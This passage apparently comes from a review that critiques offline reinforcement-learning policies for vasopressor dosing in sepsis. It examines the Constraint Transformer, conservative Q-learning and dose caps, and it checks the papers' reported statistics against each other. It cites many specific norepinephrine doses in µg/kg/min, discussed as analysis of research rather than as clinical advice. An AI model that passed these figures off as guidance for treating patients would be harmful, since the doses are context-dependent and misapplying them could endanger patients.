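Across 30 runs, each splitting patients differently into training and test sets, the policy scored about as well as physicians and much better than random doses. A policy that never gave either drug scored slightly higher than both the learned policy and physicians. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors on doses outside the data and do not claim to have solved the problem. They also redrew the plot of mortality against the difference between recommended and given doses. The U shape remained with exact doses and also appeared for the policy of never treating, so the five dose levels cannot be its only cause.

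### Larger doses from a policy held close to the records

In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) applied a stricter method to 6,660 patients from MIMIC-IV, covering the first 24 hours of sepsis in two-hour steps. One network learned to imitate physicians and proposed several treatments for each state. A second network could adjust each proposal by a small amount, at most 0.05, and the policy chose the adjusted proposal with the highest estimated value. The method is pure imitation when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and Wang and colleagues point out that it approaches DDPG when proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

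The policy learned a separate dose for each of three groups of vasopressors. It chose larger doses than physicians did for norepinephrine and phenylephrine, and for vasopressin and angiotensin II, but smaller doses for epinephrine, dopamine and dobutamine. It also chose vasopressors more often at the start, for 14.1% of patients in the first two hours and 13.7% in the next two, compared with 10.7% and 11.8% for physicians. The paper's conclusion confusingly lists norepinephrine both among the drugs that need larger doses and among those that may need smaller ones.

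The policy's estimated value was 52.47, against 13.19 for clinicians, and Wang and colleagues translated these numbers into survival rates of 84.4% and 81.3%. The policy's value is almost certainly too high. Survival earned +25 and death −25, so at 84.4% survival the final rewards average about 17. The other 35 points would have to come from falling SOFA and lactate. A patient whose SOFA score dropped from 10 to 0 would earn 10 points, and each 1 mmol/L fall in lactate within a step earns about 1.5. Hardly anyone in intensive care improves enough in a day to earn 35. The clinicians' value is about what the reward formula would give at 81.3% survival. Even with its doses held close to those in the records, the policy seems to have chosen treatments whose value its critic networks overestimated, and these may include the larger vasopressor doses.

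Wang and colleagues also reported a "safe rate" of 0.902, counting a recommendation as safe if it lay between 70% and 130% of the clinician's dose. Unlike a count of doses above a threshold, this compares the two decisions for the same patient at the same time, but it measures agreement rather than danger. A recommendation of 2.5 µg/kg/min counts as safe if the clinician gave 2.0, while a much smaller recommendation of 0.06 fails if the clinician gave 0.04. The ratio is also undefined when the clinician gave none of the drug, which was true of vasopressors for almost nine in ten patients in the first hours. If the researchers counted two zeros as a safe match, most of the 0.902 may come from patients who needed no vasopressor.

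### The count by Fang and colleagues

Fang and colleagues used unsafe doses as their reason for adding constraints to a learned policy. In a paper that first appeared in October 2024, and in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, they reported how often physicians and a DDPG policy exceeded two thresholds, in µg/kg/min:

| Event | Physicians | DDPG policy | Policy ÷ physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
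| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 3.3 |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% | 4.3 |
| Change above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 8.6 |
| Change above 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% | 11.0 |

The data came from MIMIC-III in four-hour windows, with the highest vasopressor dose in each window as the action. The first two rows are presumably the number of doses above the threshold divided by the number of all doses, and the last two are presumably the number of large differences between consecutive doses divided by the number of consecutive pairs, but Fang and colleagues do not define the denominators or say which patients the table covers. They list 14,313 and 6,275 patients, a split of about 70 to 30 that looks like a training set and a test set.

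The percentages in the first two rows are probably shares of all four-hour steps, including those in which the patient was not on the drug. In older figures from Jia and colleagues, physicians gave a vasopressor in 15% of steps. A quarter of the nonzero doses fell in the top level, and half of those exceeded 0.786. Doses above 0.786 therefore occurred in about 1.9% of all steps (15% × 25% × 50%), close to the 2.27% in the table. As a share of only the steps with a vasopressor, the physicians' figure would have been about 12%.

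The two columns are less comparable than they seem because the table uses the highest dose in each four-hour window. A 70 kg patient receives about 5.6 mg if a nurse raises the rate to 0.80 for 15 minutes during a sudden fall in blood pressure and runs it at 0.30 for the rest of the window. The same patient receives 13.4 mg if staff follow a policy's recommendation of 0.80 for the full four hours. Each case adds one dose above 0.75 to the count. If many of the physicians' high doses were brief peaks like this, the table understates how much more drug the policy would give.

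The result also conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, whose policy recommended large doses less often than physicians gave them. Both groups used the same database, four-hour windows and family of algorithms. The penalty for departing from physicians' doses is a likely reason for the difference, but the reward, the permitted dose range and the networks' random starting point could also contribute. The 7.44% therefore describes one trained policy, and other continuous-dose policies, even those trained with DDPG, should not be expected to reproduce it.

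### Almost no doses between 0.75 and 0.9

In the first two rows of the table, 99.5% of the policy's doses above 0.75 also exceeded 0.9 (7.40 out of 7.44), compared with about 75% of physicians' (1.71 out of 2.27). This difference is a clue to how the policy reached its high doses. In 10,000 decisions, the policy would recommend 744 doses above 0.75, of which only 4 would be between 0.75 and 0.9. If its high doses had been distributed like physicians', about 184 would have been in that range.

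The most likely explanation is that the actor's output was stuck at the top of its range, though this is an inference, since Fang and colleagues do not discuss the pattern. Researchers usually limit an actor's dose by passing the network's final value through a function that flattens out at both ends, such as tanh. If the range runs from zero to a maximum, an input of 3 already gives 99.8% of the maximum, and an input of 6 gives practically all of it. Because the function is nearly flat there, further training hardly lowers the dose. An actor that follows a critic's mistakenly higher values for higher doses will therefore recommend nearly the same very high dose for many different patients.

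If this is what happened, the 7.44% depends heavily on the maximum dose that the researchers set before training. With a maximum of 0.7, the same faulty actor would have produced no doses above 0.75 and would have looked safer than physicians. If the maximum had been 2.0, the share of doses above 0.75 might still have been about 7.4%, but each of those doses would have been more than twice the threshold.

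Alternatively, the policy's high doses could vary between patients over a wide range that begins well above 0.9. A histogram of the recommended doses would distinguish the two possibilities, because a single tall bar at one value would mean the output was stuck.

The second threshold adds very little about the policy for the same reason. Counts at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 would have been much more informative, and would have shown whether the policy used moderate doses at all. They would also have made the result less dependent on 0.75, which came from patients' average doses over a whole course of treatment.

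### More large changes than the high doses allow

The figures for sudden changes are harder to explain. If doses cannot be negative, two consecutive doses can differ by more than 0.75 only if the larger is above 0.75. A high dose can be part of at most two large changes, one from the dose before it and one to the dose after it, so there can be at most twice as many large changes as high doses.

For 10,000 decisions with 744 high doses, the maximum is 1,488 large changes, and reaching it would require every high dose to stand alone between two low ones. The number of consecutive pairs is slightly smaller than the number of decisions, because the first dose of each stay has no predecessor. With stays of $T$ steps on average, the share of large changes can be at most

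$$2 \times 7.44\% \times \frac{T}{T-1}$$

If stays average 13 steps, as in the similar data of Gottesman and colleagues, this comes to 16.1%. The reported 21.00% would require about 1,940 large changes in that example, about 450 more than the high doses could produce. The formula permits 21% only if stays average less than 3.5 steps, or about 14 hours. Fang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

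The figure is even harder to reach if the study compared the policy's dose with the physician's previous dose, which the patient had actually received. A large difference would then need a high dose from the policy (7.44% of decisions) or a high previous dose from the physician (2.27%). Together these account for at most about 10% of decisions, or slightly more after adjusting for the first step of each stay.

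Negative doses could produce the excess. A network whose output has no lower limit might recommend −0.4 in one step and 0.4 in the next, a change of 0.8 even though neither dose is high. Negative doses have no clinical meaning, and a hospital system would have to treat them as zero, but a program that counts differences between steps would include them.

The last two rows may also have a different denominator, such as patients instead of decisions. The 2.45% for physicians is very close to the 2.6% of patients in whom Jia and colleagues found at least one sudden major change. If 2.45% were a share of decisions, physicians would have made roughly one large change for every high dose they gave. That seems too many, since staff often keep patients in severe shock on high doses for a day or more, and a day of such doses starts and stops only once. Both figures are plausible as shares of patients,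 in which case the policy would have made a sudden large change at least once in about a fifth of stays. This is a guess from the numbers, and a calculation error could also explain them.

The denominator is still unsettled, so the safest way to use these two rows is to compare the figures within each row. If the researchers processed both sets of doses in the same way, the policy made large changes far more often than physicians did. A policy that alternates between the top and bottom of its range would produce such frequent large changes.

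### The same totals, different patients

Even if every figure in the table is right, the totals do not show who received the high doses. In 10,000 decisions, the policy recommends more than 0.75 in 744 and physicians give more than 0.75 in 227. The two sets of decisions may overlap completely, not at all, or somewhere in between:

| Dose above 0.75, in 10,000 decisions | Complete overlap | No overlap |
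|---|---|---|
| Physician and policy | 227 | 0 |
| Policy only | 517 | 744 |
| Physician only | 0 | 227 |
| Neither | 9,256 | 9,029 |

The same 7.44% and 2.27% could result from complete overlap between the policy's high doses and the physicians', or from no overlap. With complete overlap, the policy gives a high dose whenever a physician did and adds 517 more. A clinician might see this policy as treating shock too aggressively but at least recognizing it. With no overlap, the policy would be much more dangerous, because it withholds a high dose from every patient whose physician thought one necessary and gives it in 744 other cases.

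Matching totals can be equally misleading. A program that randomly reassigned physicians' doses among patients would exceed 0.75 µg/kg/min in exactly 2.27% of decisions, as physicians do, and so pass a test based on totals. But it might give 1.5 µg/kg/min to a patient with a MAP of 90 mmHg who does not need the drug, and nothing to a patient in deep shock.

The decisions in which only the policy exceeds the threshold also vary widely, though each counts once. In one, a physician might have given 0.70 to a patient with a MAP of 50, and the policy recommends 0.95. That is an increase of about a third, and many clinicians would also raise the dose. In another, a physician might have given 0.05 to a patient with a MAP of 80, and the policy again recommends 0.95, which is 19 times the physician's dose for a patient whose pressure is already above target.

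### What a fuller count would report

The first thing missing is a paired count like the one above, with the actual overlap filled in. Studies should also report the difference between the two doses in µg/kg/min, not only as a ratio, so that neither a change from 0.70 to 0.95 nor one from 0.04 to 0.06 looks disastrous. Wang and colleagues compared doses decision by decision but set no limit on the dose itself, while Fang and colleagues set a limit but published only totals.

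Each count should be reported with blood pressure. Grouping the 517 to 744 policy-only decisions by MAP (below 65, 65 to 95, and above 95 mmHg) would separate possible undertreatment by physicians from likely overdoses by the policy. Festor and colleagues' rule against high doses applies only to the group above 95 mmHg. The pressure must be the last reading before the decision, so that the physician's dose has not yet affected it.

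Confidence intervals matter too, although sampling error is unlikely to explain the main result. Decisions from the same patient resemble one another, so a cautious calculation might count each of the 6,275 patients in the smaller group as one independent decision. The standard errors are then about 0.33 percentage points for the policy and 0.19 for physicians, much smaller than the difference of 5.17 points. Training adds more uncertainty than sampling. Another random start might produce an actor that gets stuck at a dose of zero instead of the maximum, and the share of high doses could fall from 7% to almost nothing. Researchers would need to train the policy many times, as Huang and colleagues did in 30 runs, and report how much the share varies.

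Finally, each count should be reported at several thresholds, with its denominator and the maximum dose the policy could choose. For sudden changes, it would help to report increases and decreases separately, because they carry different risks. A file with one row per decision, listing the patient's number, the time, the last MAP, the physician's dose and the policy's dose, would be enough to produce all of this without new patients or another trial.

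## 2024–2025: constraints learned from physicians' decisions

Fang and colleagues counted the DDPG policy's high doses to show why a learned policy needs safety constraints. A fixed ceiling of 0.75 µg/kg/min would have removed those doses, but it would apply to every patient regardless of blood pressure. The researchers instead trained a neural network to infer from hospital records which decisions physicians avoid, and then trained a policy to avoid them too. The new policy's highest dose was 0.11 µg/kg/min, which is too little for many patients in septic shock.

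### Maximizing reward under a limit on cost

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost function $c$, which gives each decision a number for its risk, and a limit $\epsilon$ on the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \epsilon$$

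Suppose the cost is 1 for every dose above 0.75 and 0 for every other dose, with no discounting, and the limit is 0.2. The policy may then give up to one high dose per five patients on average. Because the limit applies to the average, the policy could give ten high doses to one patient in 50 and none to the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a soft constraint. If the limit is zero, the constraint is hard, and no patient may receive a high dose.

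Training usually handles the limit by subtracting the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\right] + \lambda\epsilon$$

Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy's expected cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for risky decisions. Once the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ can fall. Festor and colleagues used a similar penalty but kept it fixed at 30 points.

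A fixed penalty can stop working when circumstances change. In an example from the survey, a route through a forbidden place earns 10 points and a detour earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the forbidden route to 8.5, which makes the detour better. If the detour earned only 8, the same penalty would be too small, but a constraint would still rule out the forbidden route. A penalty on high vasopressor doses could fail in the same way at a hospital whose records make those doses look more valuable.

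### Working back from what experts avoid

Constrained learning still requires someone to write the cost function, and clinicians disagree on where a dangerous dose begins. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to infer the function from experts' decisions. It assumes that the reward is known and that the experts earned as much of it as they could while following an unwritten rule. If a different course of action would have earned more reward and the experts never took it, the method treats that course as forbidden by the rule.

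Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for the shortest path across a grid. The experts take a detour, so the program marks part of the direct path as forbidden and searches again. It repeats this until its path matches theirs.

Constraints on vasopressor doses are harder to infer, because nobody knows what reward an untried dose would have earned. In the earlier imaginary example, physicians gave patients in the woman's state 0.10, 0.20 or 0.50 µg/kg/min, while the critic assigned its highest value to 2.0. An inverse method would infer that 2.0 is forbidden because no physician chose it. That result is sensible, but the critic's high value was a mistake, so the physicians were not passing up a high reward when they avoided that dose.

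The records also don't determine where the limit lies. A rule that forbids every dose above 0.51 fits the three recorded doses as well as a rule that starts at 0.75 or 1.9. Liu, Xu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. Forbidding every decision that the experts never made would always fit the data, so researchers usually add a preference for constraints that forbid as little as possible. This preference simplifies the answer, but it can't establish the dose at which the drug starts to harm patients.

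Early versions of the method let a program try out its policy and compare the results with the experts' behavior, which cannot be done with patients in shock. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* introduced a version that works from stored records. It looks for patterns of behavior that would earn more reward than the experts did. In each pattern, it assigns a cost to at least one decision that the experts never made. The method assumes that the experts did as well as the rules allow, so any behavior that earns more must break a rule.

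### How the Constraint Transformer learns a cost

Fang and colleagues applied the same logic to sepsis. Their method, the Constraint Transformer, is named after the type of neural network that computes the cost. A transformer processes a whole sequence and learns how much weight to give each part.

Fang and colleagues first train a model of patients on the hospital records, so that it can generate artificial stays one decision at a time. They then set a target reward higher than patients realistically achieve, and the model generates sequences of states and doses that it has learned to associate with such a reward. They label these generated stays as violations and the stays that physicians managed as safe.

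Next, the transformer learns to tell the two sets apart. In the usual form of this step, described in the survey, a network estimates the probability $\phi$ that a decision is allowed, and training maximizes

$$\sum_{\text{physicians}} \log \phi(s,a)\ -\ \sum_{\text{generated}} \log \phi(s,a)$$

This raises $\phi$ for physicians' decisions and lowers it for generated ones. The cost can then be $1-\phi$. If the woman's recorded dose of 0.20 has a $\phi$ of 0.9 and a generated dose of 1.5 has a $\phi$ of 0.3, their costs are 0.1 and 0.7.

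The Constraint Transformer bases its score on the patient's earlier states and doses as well as the current ones. This improves on a score that uses only the present state, which would treat the same dose alike for any two patients whose current measurements matched. A dose of 0.60 may be reasonable for a patient who has been on 0.55 all morning, but it is a large jump for someone who was on no vasopressor an hour ago. The network also gives some steps in a stay more weight than others, so a few critical hours can dominate the total.

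Finally, the learned score serves as the cost function when Fang and colleagues train the dosing policy.

A generated stay counts as a violation because its target reward was unrealistically high, not because a clinician judged it dangerous. The label covers every decision in the stay, even if one dose in 13 steps is absurd and the other 12 are ordinary. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that when the two sets overlap like this, training receives conflicting signals and may mark safe states as unsafe.

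The artificial stays also may not contain overdoses. In the hospital records, the patients who did best mostly received little or no vasopressor. A model set to generate stays with excellent outcomes might therefore include hardly any of the drug, and the network would then learn to penalize small doses. Whether the cost function penalizes high doses depends on which stays the patient model generates.

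### No high doses, and a maximum of 0.11

The Constraint Transformer recommended no doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min, the problem that motivated the work. But its highest recommended dose was 0.11 µg/kg/min, barely inside the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Fang and colleagues give as typical.

Most patients in septic shock need more than the policy's maximum dose at some point. Among Kasugai and colleagues' patients, the median peak dose on the first day was more than twice that maximum. The policy could not have recommended the dose of 0.20 that raised the hypothetical woman's MAP from 56 to 66 mmHg. For a patient with a MAP of 50 mmHg on a dose of 0.50, it would recommend cutting the dose by at least 78%.

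Jia and colleagues found that physicians gave a vasopressor in 15% of four-hour steps, and about half of the nonzero doses in MIMIC-III are above 0.20. Roughly estimated, the new policy's dose would therefore be at least 0.09 below the physician's in about 7.5% of all steps. The DDPG policy exceeded 0.75 in 7.44% of its doses. The learned constraint eliminated those overdoses but seems to have introduced shortfalls in about as many decisions, and the table of high doses omits the shortfalls.

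Counting sudden changes doesn't reveal the problem either. The policy's doses all lie between 0 and 0.11, so its consecutive recommendations can never differ by more than 0.75. But if staff handed over a patient who was on 0.90, following the policy would cut the dose by at least 0.79 in one step, which could be catastrophic.

Fang and colleagues claim that their policy, the Constraint Transformer, is not over-conservative. They compare it with a policy trained on a cost function that they wrote by hand, whose highest dose was 0.0011. In an appendix, they rightly call this dose insufficient, since a common starting dose of 0.05 is about 45 times as large. The Constraint Transformer's maximum is 0.11, or 100 times the other policy's. That makes it less extreme than a policy that in effect withholds the drug, but doesn't show that it can treat shock.

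Physicians sometimes overtreat, and some patients on 0.20 might have managed on 0.11 with more fluid or a lower pressure target. It is much less plausible that no patient in the data needed more than 0.11. A dose of 0.11 may well be right for a patient whose MAP is already 75 mmHg.

Mislabeling ordinary decisions could have lowered the recommended doses. Or the policy may recommend something like an average over patients who look similar in the records. The four nonzero doses that Jia and colleagues used average about 0.31. If 15% of similar patients received 0.31 and the others received none, the average would be about 0.05. None of the patients needs that dose, but it minimizes the total squared difference from the doses they received.

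Festor and colleagues' rule on untreated low pressure would catch only some of the worst cases, because it applies only when the patient receives no vasopressor at all. A policy that gives 0.02 to a patient with a MAP of 50 passes, although so small a dose will do very little at that pressure. It would be useful to report, alongside the count above 0.75, the share of decisions with a MAP below 65 in which the policy recommends less than the patient is already receiving.

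### A score that favors withholding the drug

Fang and colleagues also tried to measure how close each policy came to the best possible one. They compared the recommended dose with the dose given, took the patients for whom the two were nearest, and calculated the share who survived. A higher share is supposed to mean a better policy. (The printed formula keeps the sign of the difference, so ranking by it literally would put the largest negative differences first. Presumably they ranked by size.)

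The Constraint Transformer scored 65.20%, the policy with the hand-written cost 59.85%, and DDPG 51.45%. The policy with the hand-written cost gives practically no vasopressor to anyone, so by this measure, withholding the drug from every patient in septic shock scores more than eight points higher than following DDPG's doses.

This measure has the same flaw as the U-shaped mortality curves. If a policy recommends no drug, the closest patients are those who received none, and they were the least ill. The table applies the measure to the 1,000 invented patients from the earlier example of those curves, in which 10% of patients given no drug died, compared with 20% of those given 0.10 and 50% of those given 0.60. Each of the three policies in the table recommends a single dose for everybody and is scored on the 500 closest patients.

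| Dose recommended for everyone (µg/kg/min) | The 500 nearest patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 on no vasopressor | 450 (90%) |
| 0.10 | 150 on 0.10 and 350 on none | 435 (87%) |
| 0.60 | 50 on 0.60, 150 on 0.10 and 300 on none | 415 (83%) |

The score falls as the recommended dose rises, even though the dose does not affect survival. A policy that never recommends a dose above 0.11 therefore scores near the favorable end of the scale, whether or not it gives the drug to the right patients.

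The same bias has also been found in learned policies. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, concluded that confounding by severity had biased the policies they examined against aggressive treatment. A score with the same bias can't detect this problem. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still describes such confounding as the core problem in acute care.

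The new policy's score of 65.20% was 5.35 points higher than the zero-drug policy's, so withholding the drug doesn't fully explain it. But Fang and colleagues also tested a version without any cost function, which scored 62.45%. That version accounted for 11 of the 13.75 points gained over DDPG, and the learned constraint added the other 2.75. If each score came from 1,000 patients, the difference between two independent groups would have a standard error of about two points.

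Another experiment varied the target reward used to generate the violations. The vasopressor score ranged only from 56.75% to 58.84%, which suggests that the exact target matters little. But all of these scores are below 65.20%, and even below the zero-drug policy's 59.85% in the main comparison. The two experiments may have used different settings or combined the two drugs differently, and until that is clear, the lead over the zero-drug policy is hard to rely on.

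The scores are also oddly low overall. About 14% of the patients in Raghu and colleagues' MIMIC-III data died in hospital, so about 86% of patients picked at random should be survivors. Scores of 51% to 65% suggest that the patients sampled were much sicker or were deliberately chosen to include similar numbers of survivors and deaths. If half the sample survived, a policy unrelated to outcome would score about 50%, and DDPG's 51.45% would be close to chance.

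A fairer test would compare only patients who were about equally ill, such as those with a MAP below 65 mmHg and raised lactate. People who never needed treatment could then no longer fill the group of patients nearest to a zero-drug policy. Unrecorded differences in severity would still distort the result, but less than they do now.

### Two figures that point the other way

Fang and colleagues also report a *doubly robust* estimate, a type of off-policy evaluation that combines a model's predictions with importance weights. For a single decision it is

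$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat{V}(s_i) + \rho_i\,\bigl(G_i - \hat{Q}(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Each patient's contribution starts with the model's predicted return under the new policy, $\hat{V}(s_i)$. The method then adds the patient's actual return minus the model's prediction for the treatment the patient received, multiplied by the importance weight $\rho_i$. Suppose the model predicts 20 for the woman under the new policy and 30 for her recorded dose, and her actual return is 100. With a weight of 0.5, her contribution is 20 + 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 55. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are correct.

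The Constraint Transformer scored −3.08 by this standard evaluation method, the lowest value in the table, although it ranked first by the share of survivors.

The −3.08 doesn't prove that the new policy would harm patients. If the policy never gives more than 0.11, every decision with a larger recorded dose has a weight of zero, and only the model's prediction remains. The doubly robust estimate is then no better than the model for patients in severe shock, who matter most here. Still, anyone who accepts the 65.20% as evidence for the policy needs a reason to dismiss the −3.08.

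The reported vasopressor error appears to measure how far each policy's doses were from physicians' doses. It was 0.32 for the zero-drug policy and 1.13 for the Constraint Transformer, but an error of 1.13 is incompatible with a highest dose of 0.11.

A policy that always recommends zero has an error equal to the typical size of physicians' doses, here 0.32. Raising some recommendations from 0 to at most 0.11 moves each at most 0.11 further from the physician's dose, so the error can't exceed 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43, whether it is a mean absolute error or a root mean square error. If the table gives the mean squared error instead, the maximum is about 0.46, still less than half of 1.13.

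Taken at face value, the error supports the opposite conclusion about safety. If physicians' doses had a typical size of 0.32 and the policy differed from them by 1.13, the policy's doses must have had a typical size of at least 0.81. Some of them would then have exceeded 0.75, unless they were negative.

The two results could come from different versions of the model or from doses on different scales, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Publishing the recommended doses would resolve the conflict. Until then, the conflict weakens both the claim that no dose exceeded 0.75 and the criticism that the policy gives too little vasopressor, because both depend on the same reported doses.

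### If physicians' decisions are not optimal

Fang and colleagues concede that their method assumes physicians' decisions are optimal, which is a much stronger assumption than that physicians are usually careful. It means that the recorded treatment was the best available within the unwritten rules, so any treatment with a better result must break them.

The assumption that physicians choose the best permitted dose weakens the case for training a policy. If they always did, a program that copied them would do just as well. Reinforcement learning can improve on their decisions only when they choose a worse dose, and in those cases this method may mistake the better dose for a violation of the constraints.

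Early norepinephrine, for example, did well in the CENSER trial. If physicians in the database usually started it late, a patient model set to produce excellent outcomes might generate stays in which the drug starts early. The Constraint Transformer would count those stays as violations and could learn to penalize starting early.

Physicians' mistakes also enter the data as examples of safe treatment. Festor and colleagues counted many cases in which low blood pressure went untreated. Physicians had good reasons in some of these cases and the rest were probably lapses, but the method labels them all as safe.

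Physicians also disagree, as they did over the dose in the imaginary woman's state. They may have seen differences between the patients that the database doesn't record, in which case the recorded state has too little information to support a cost function. If they didn't, at least some of them gave a dose that was not the best one.

Decisions to stop treatment cause a related problem, because they leave records of very sick patients receiving falling doses. Ren and Liao (2026) warn in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* that policies can copy this pattern in patients who should receive full treatment. They changed the measurements of patients from MIMIC-III and checked how two transformer-based policies responded. One lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate can mean the organs are short of blood and guidelines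 call for more resuscitation.

The second policy, trained with safeguards against rare actions and misleading associations, responded as the guidelines suggest. Ren and Liao argue that the usual measures of error cannot reveal the first policy's fault, because policies score well on them by agreeing with the records. Running the same test on the Constraint Transformer, by lowering a patient's MAP in the input from 65 to 45 mmHg and changing nothing else, would show whether the recommended dose rises and whether it stops at 0.11.

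Other researchers have tried to rely less on the assumption that physicians' decisions are perfect. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues criticize methods that restrict only the choice of action, because these imitate clinicians without controlling which states the patient enters afterwards. For vasopressors, controlling those states would mean checking whether a low dose leaves the patient with low blood pressure for hours.

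*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, by Benac, Sharma and colleagues, assumes only that physicians' decisions are near-optimal. The method uses this assumption to estimate how patients respond to treatment, including where records are sparse, and was tested on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The weaker assumption leaves room for a policy to improve on physicians, but the method still requires most of their decisions to be nearly right. The records alone can't confirm this for patients on the highest doses, who often die whatever their physicians choose.

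## Limits on the doses a policy may choose, and filters on its output

The Constraint Transformer infers its limits from physicians' decisions, so the limits are only as good as those decisions. Other researchers set limits directly. Some kept policies close to treatments common in the records, and others narrowed the range of doses or checked each recommendation before anyone could act on it. These safeguards remove many extreme doses, but they can also block a dose that a patient needs.

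### Staying close to recorded treatments

An offline algorithm cannot correct its estimate for a dose that nobody gave, so the simplest protection is to rule such doses out. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues did this in 2021 with a table of 200 patient states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Their program can't recommend a combination that is missing from the records for the patient's state, so it never recommends a vasopressor in a state where physicians gave none.

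The program also offers the physician more than one option. The researchers recalculated the value of every treatment 100 times, each time from a random resample of the patients. The program accepts treatments whose values are close to the best, rejects those with clearly lower values, and marks unobserved treatments separately. It can therefore reject a treatment for its low estimated value even if the treatment is very common. The program rejected 69.9% of the treatments that physicians had given. That share depends partly on the number of recalculations. With 1,000 instead of 100, the statistical test would reject more treatments without any new patient data.

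Resampling gives little protection against rare treatments that look good by chance. Ji and colleagues found one such treatment that six patients had received, all of whom survived. Every resample that includes any of the six shows perfect survival for that treatment, so the estimate hardly varies and looks reliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such coincidences. The method doesn't limit the dose either, because the top vasopressor level starts at the equivalent of about 0.20 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and has no upper limit.

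### Conservative Q-learning

In 2020, Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value of unfamiliar doses without forbidding them. For a choice among dose levels, it adds this penalty to the error that training minimizes:

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \pi_{\text{phys}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right]$$

The logarithm is close to the highest value the network assigns to any dose in state $s$, and the sum after the minus sign is the average value it assigns to the doses physicians gave. The penalty is large when the network assigns some dose a much higher value than the recorded ones, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight.

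In the earlier example of the imaginary woman, physicians gave 0.10 µg/kg/min in 50% of similar cases, 0.20 in 40% and 0.50 in 10%. The critic valued these doses at 50, 51 and 54, and it valued 2.0, which nobody had given, at 69. The penalty is about $\alpha(69 - 50.8) = 18.2\alpha$. Lowering the critic's value for 2.0 to 40 reduces the penalty to about $3.3\alpha$, and the records contain nothing that would raise that value again. The policy now recommends 0.50, which has the highest remaining value.

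That is much safer than 2.0, but it is based on only ten of the 100 recorded cases. A larger $\alpha$ would push the policy towards 0.10. The penalty by itself is smallest when the values rank the doses by how often physicians gave them, so a heavily penalized policy copies the most common treatment.

In sepsis, the most common treatment is very little of either drug. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 18,923 stays from MIMIC-III. Physicians chose the lowest level of both drugs in 27.1% of steps, so a policy that always did the same would have matched them that often. The learned policy matched them in 30.1% of steps, so a conservative policy can still differ from physicians most of the time.

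The researchers worried that such a policy would treat patients too cautiously, so they repeated rare treatments in the training data, in one version up to about 24 times as often as they had occurred. The policy then chose the highest levels of both drugs more often. Its estimated value rose from 0.175 to 0.210, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. That gain may be due to chance, since the standard deviations across three runs were 0.018 and 0.035. Repetition also weakens the original protection, because a treatment that six patients had received and survived could appear about 140 times and would no longer be penalized as rare.

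Nambiar and colleagues enforced strict safety rules only in a separate task, the choice of diabetes drugs. Their program removes the forbidden options and picks the permitted one with the highest value:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{allowed}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

One rule forbids starting metformin when kidney function is very poor. Before filtering, recommendations from conservative Q-learning followed each of the four rules at least 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% to 94.3% for ordinary double Q-learning, so the filter had little to change. The same formula would work for vasopressors, but the researchers set no rules for them.

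Conservative Q-learning is also slow, because training must estimate the value of untried actions at every step. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) avoids this computation by measuring, before training, how far each recorded treatment lies from its ten nearest neighbors in the data. It then applies a penalty that lowers the reward for isolated treatments. On MIMIC-III, the resulting policy deviated slightly more from physicians' vasopressor doses than the same method without the penalty (0.572 against 0.496), and agreed with physicians slightly less often on extreme treatments (97.86% against 98.42%). By these measures, the penalty did not make the policy safer. One reason may be that it lowers the reward only for treatments that physicians gave, including unusual doses they chose for good reasons.

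### Keeping norepinephrine at or below 0.5

A policy can only choose doses within its action space, however wrong its value estimates are. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies this limit to a clinical decision support system (CDSS) that turns vasopressin on or off and sets norepinephrine at up to 0.5 µg/kg/min. The researchers trained the system on MIMIC-IV and on eICU, a database from many American hospitals, and compared several ways of expressing the norepinephrine dose.

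| Form of the choice | Doses available (µg/kg/min) | Largest change in one step | Estimated gain over clinicians' 112.0 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | any above 0, up to 0.5 | almost 0.5 | 6.8 (−0.8 to 14.2) |
| Three levels | 0.08, 0.25, 0.42 | 0.33 | 9.0 (2.6 to 15.3) |
| Ten levels | 0.025 to 0.475 | 0.45 | 29.5 (20.1 to 38.3) |
| Stepwise | current dose, or 0.05 or 0.1 more or less | 0.1 | not reported |

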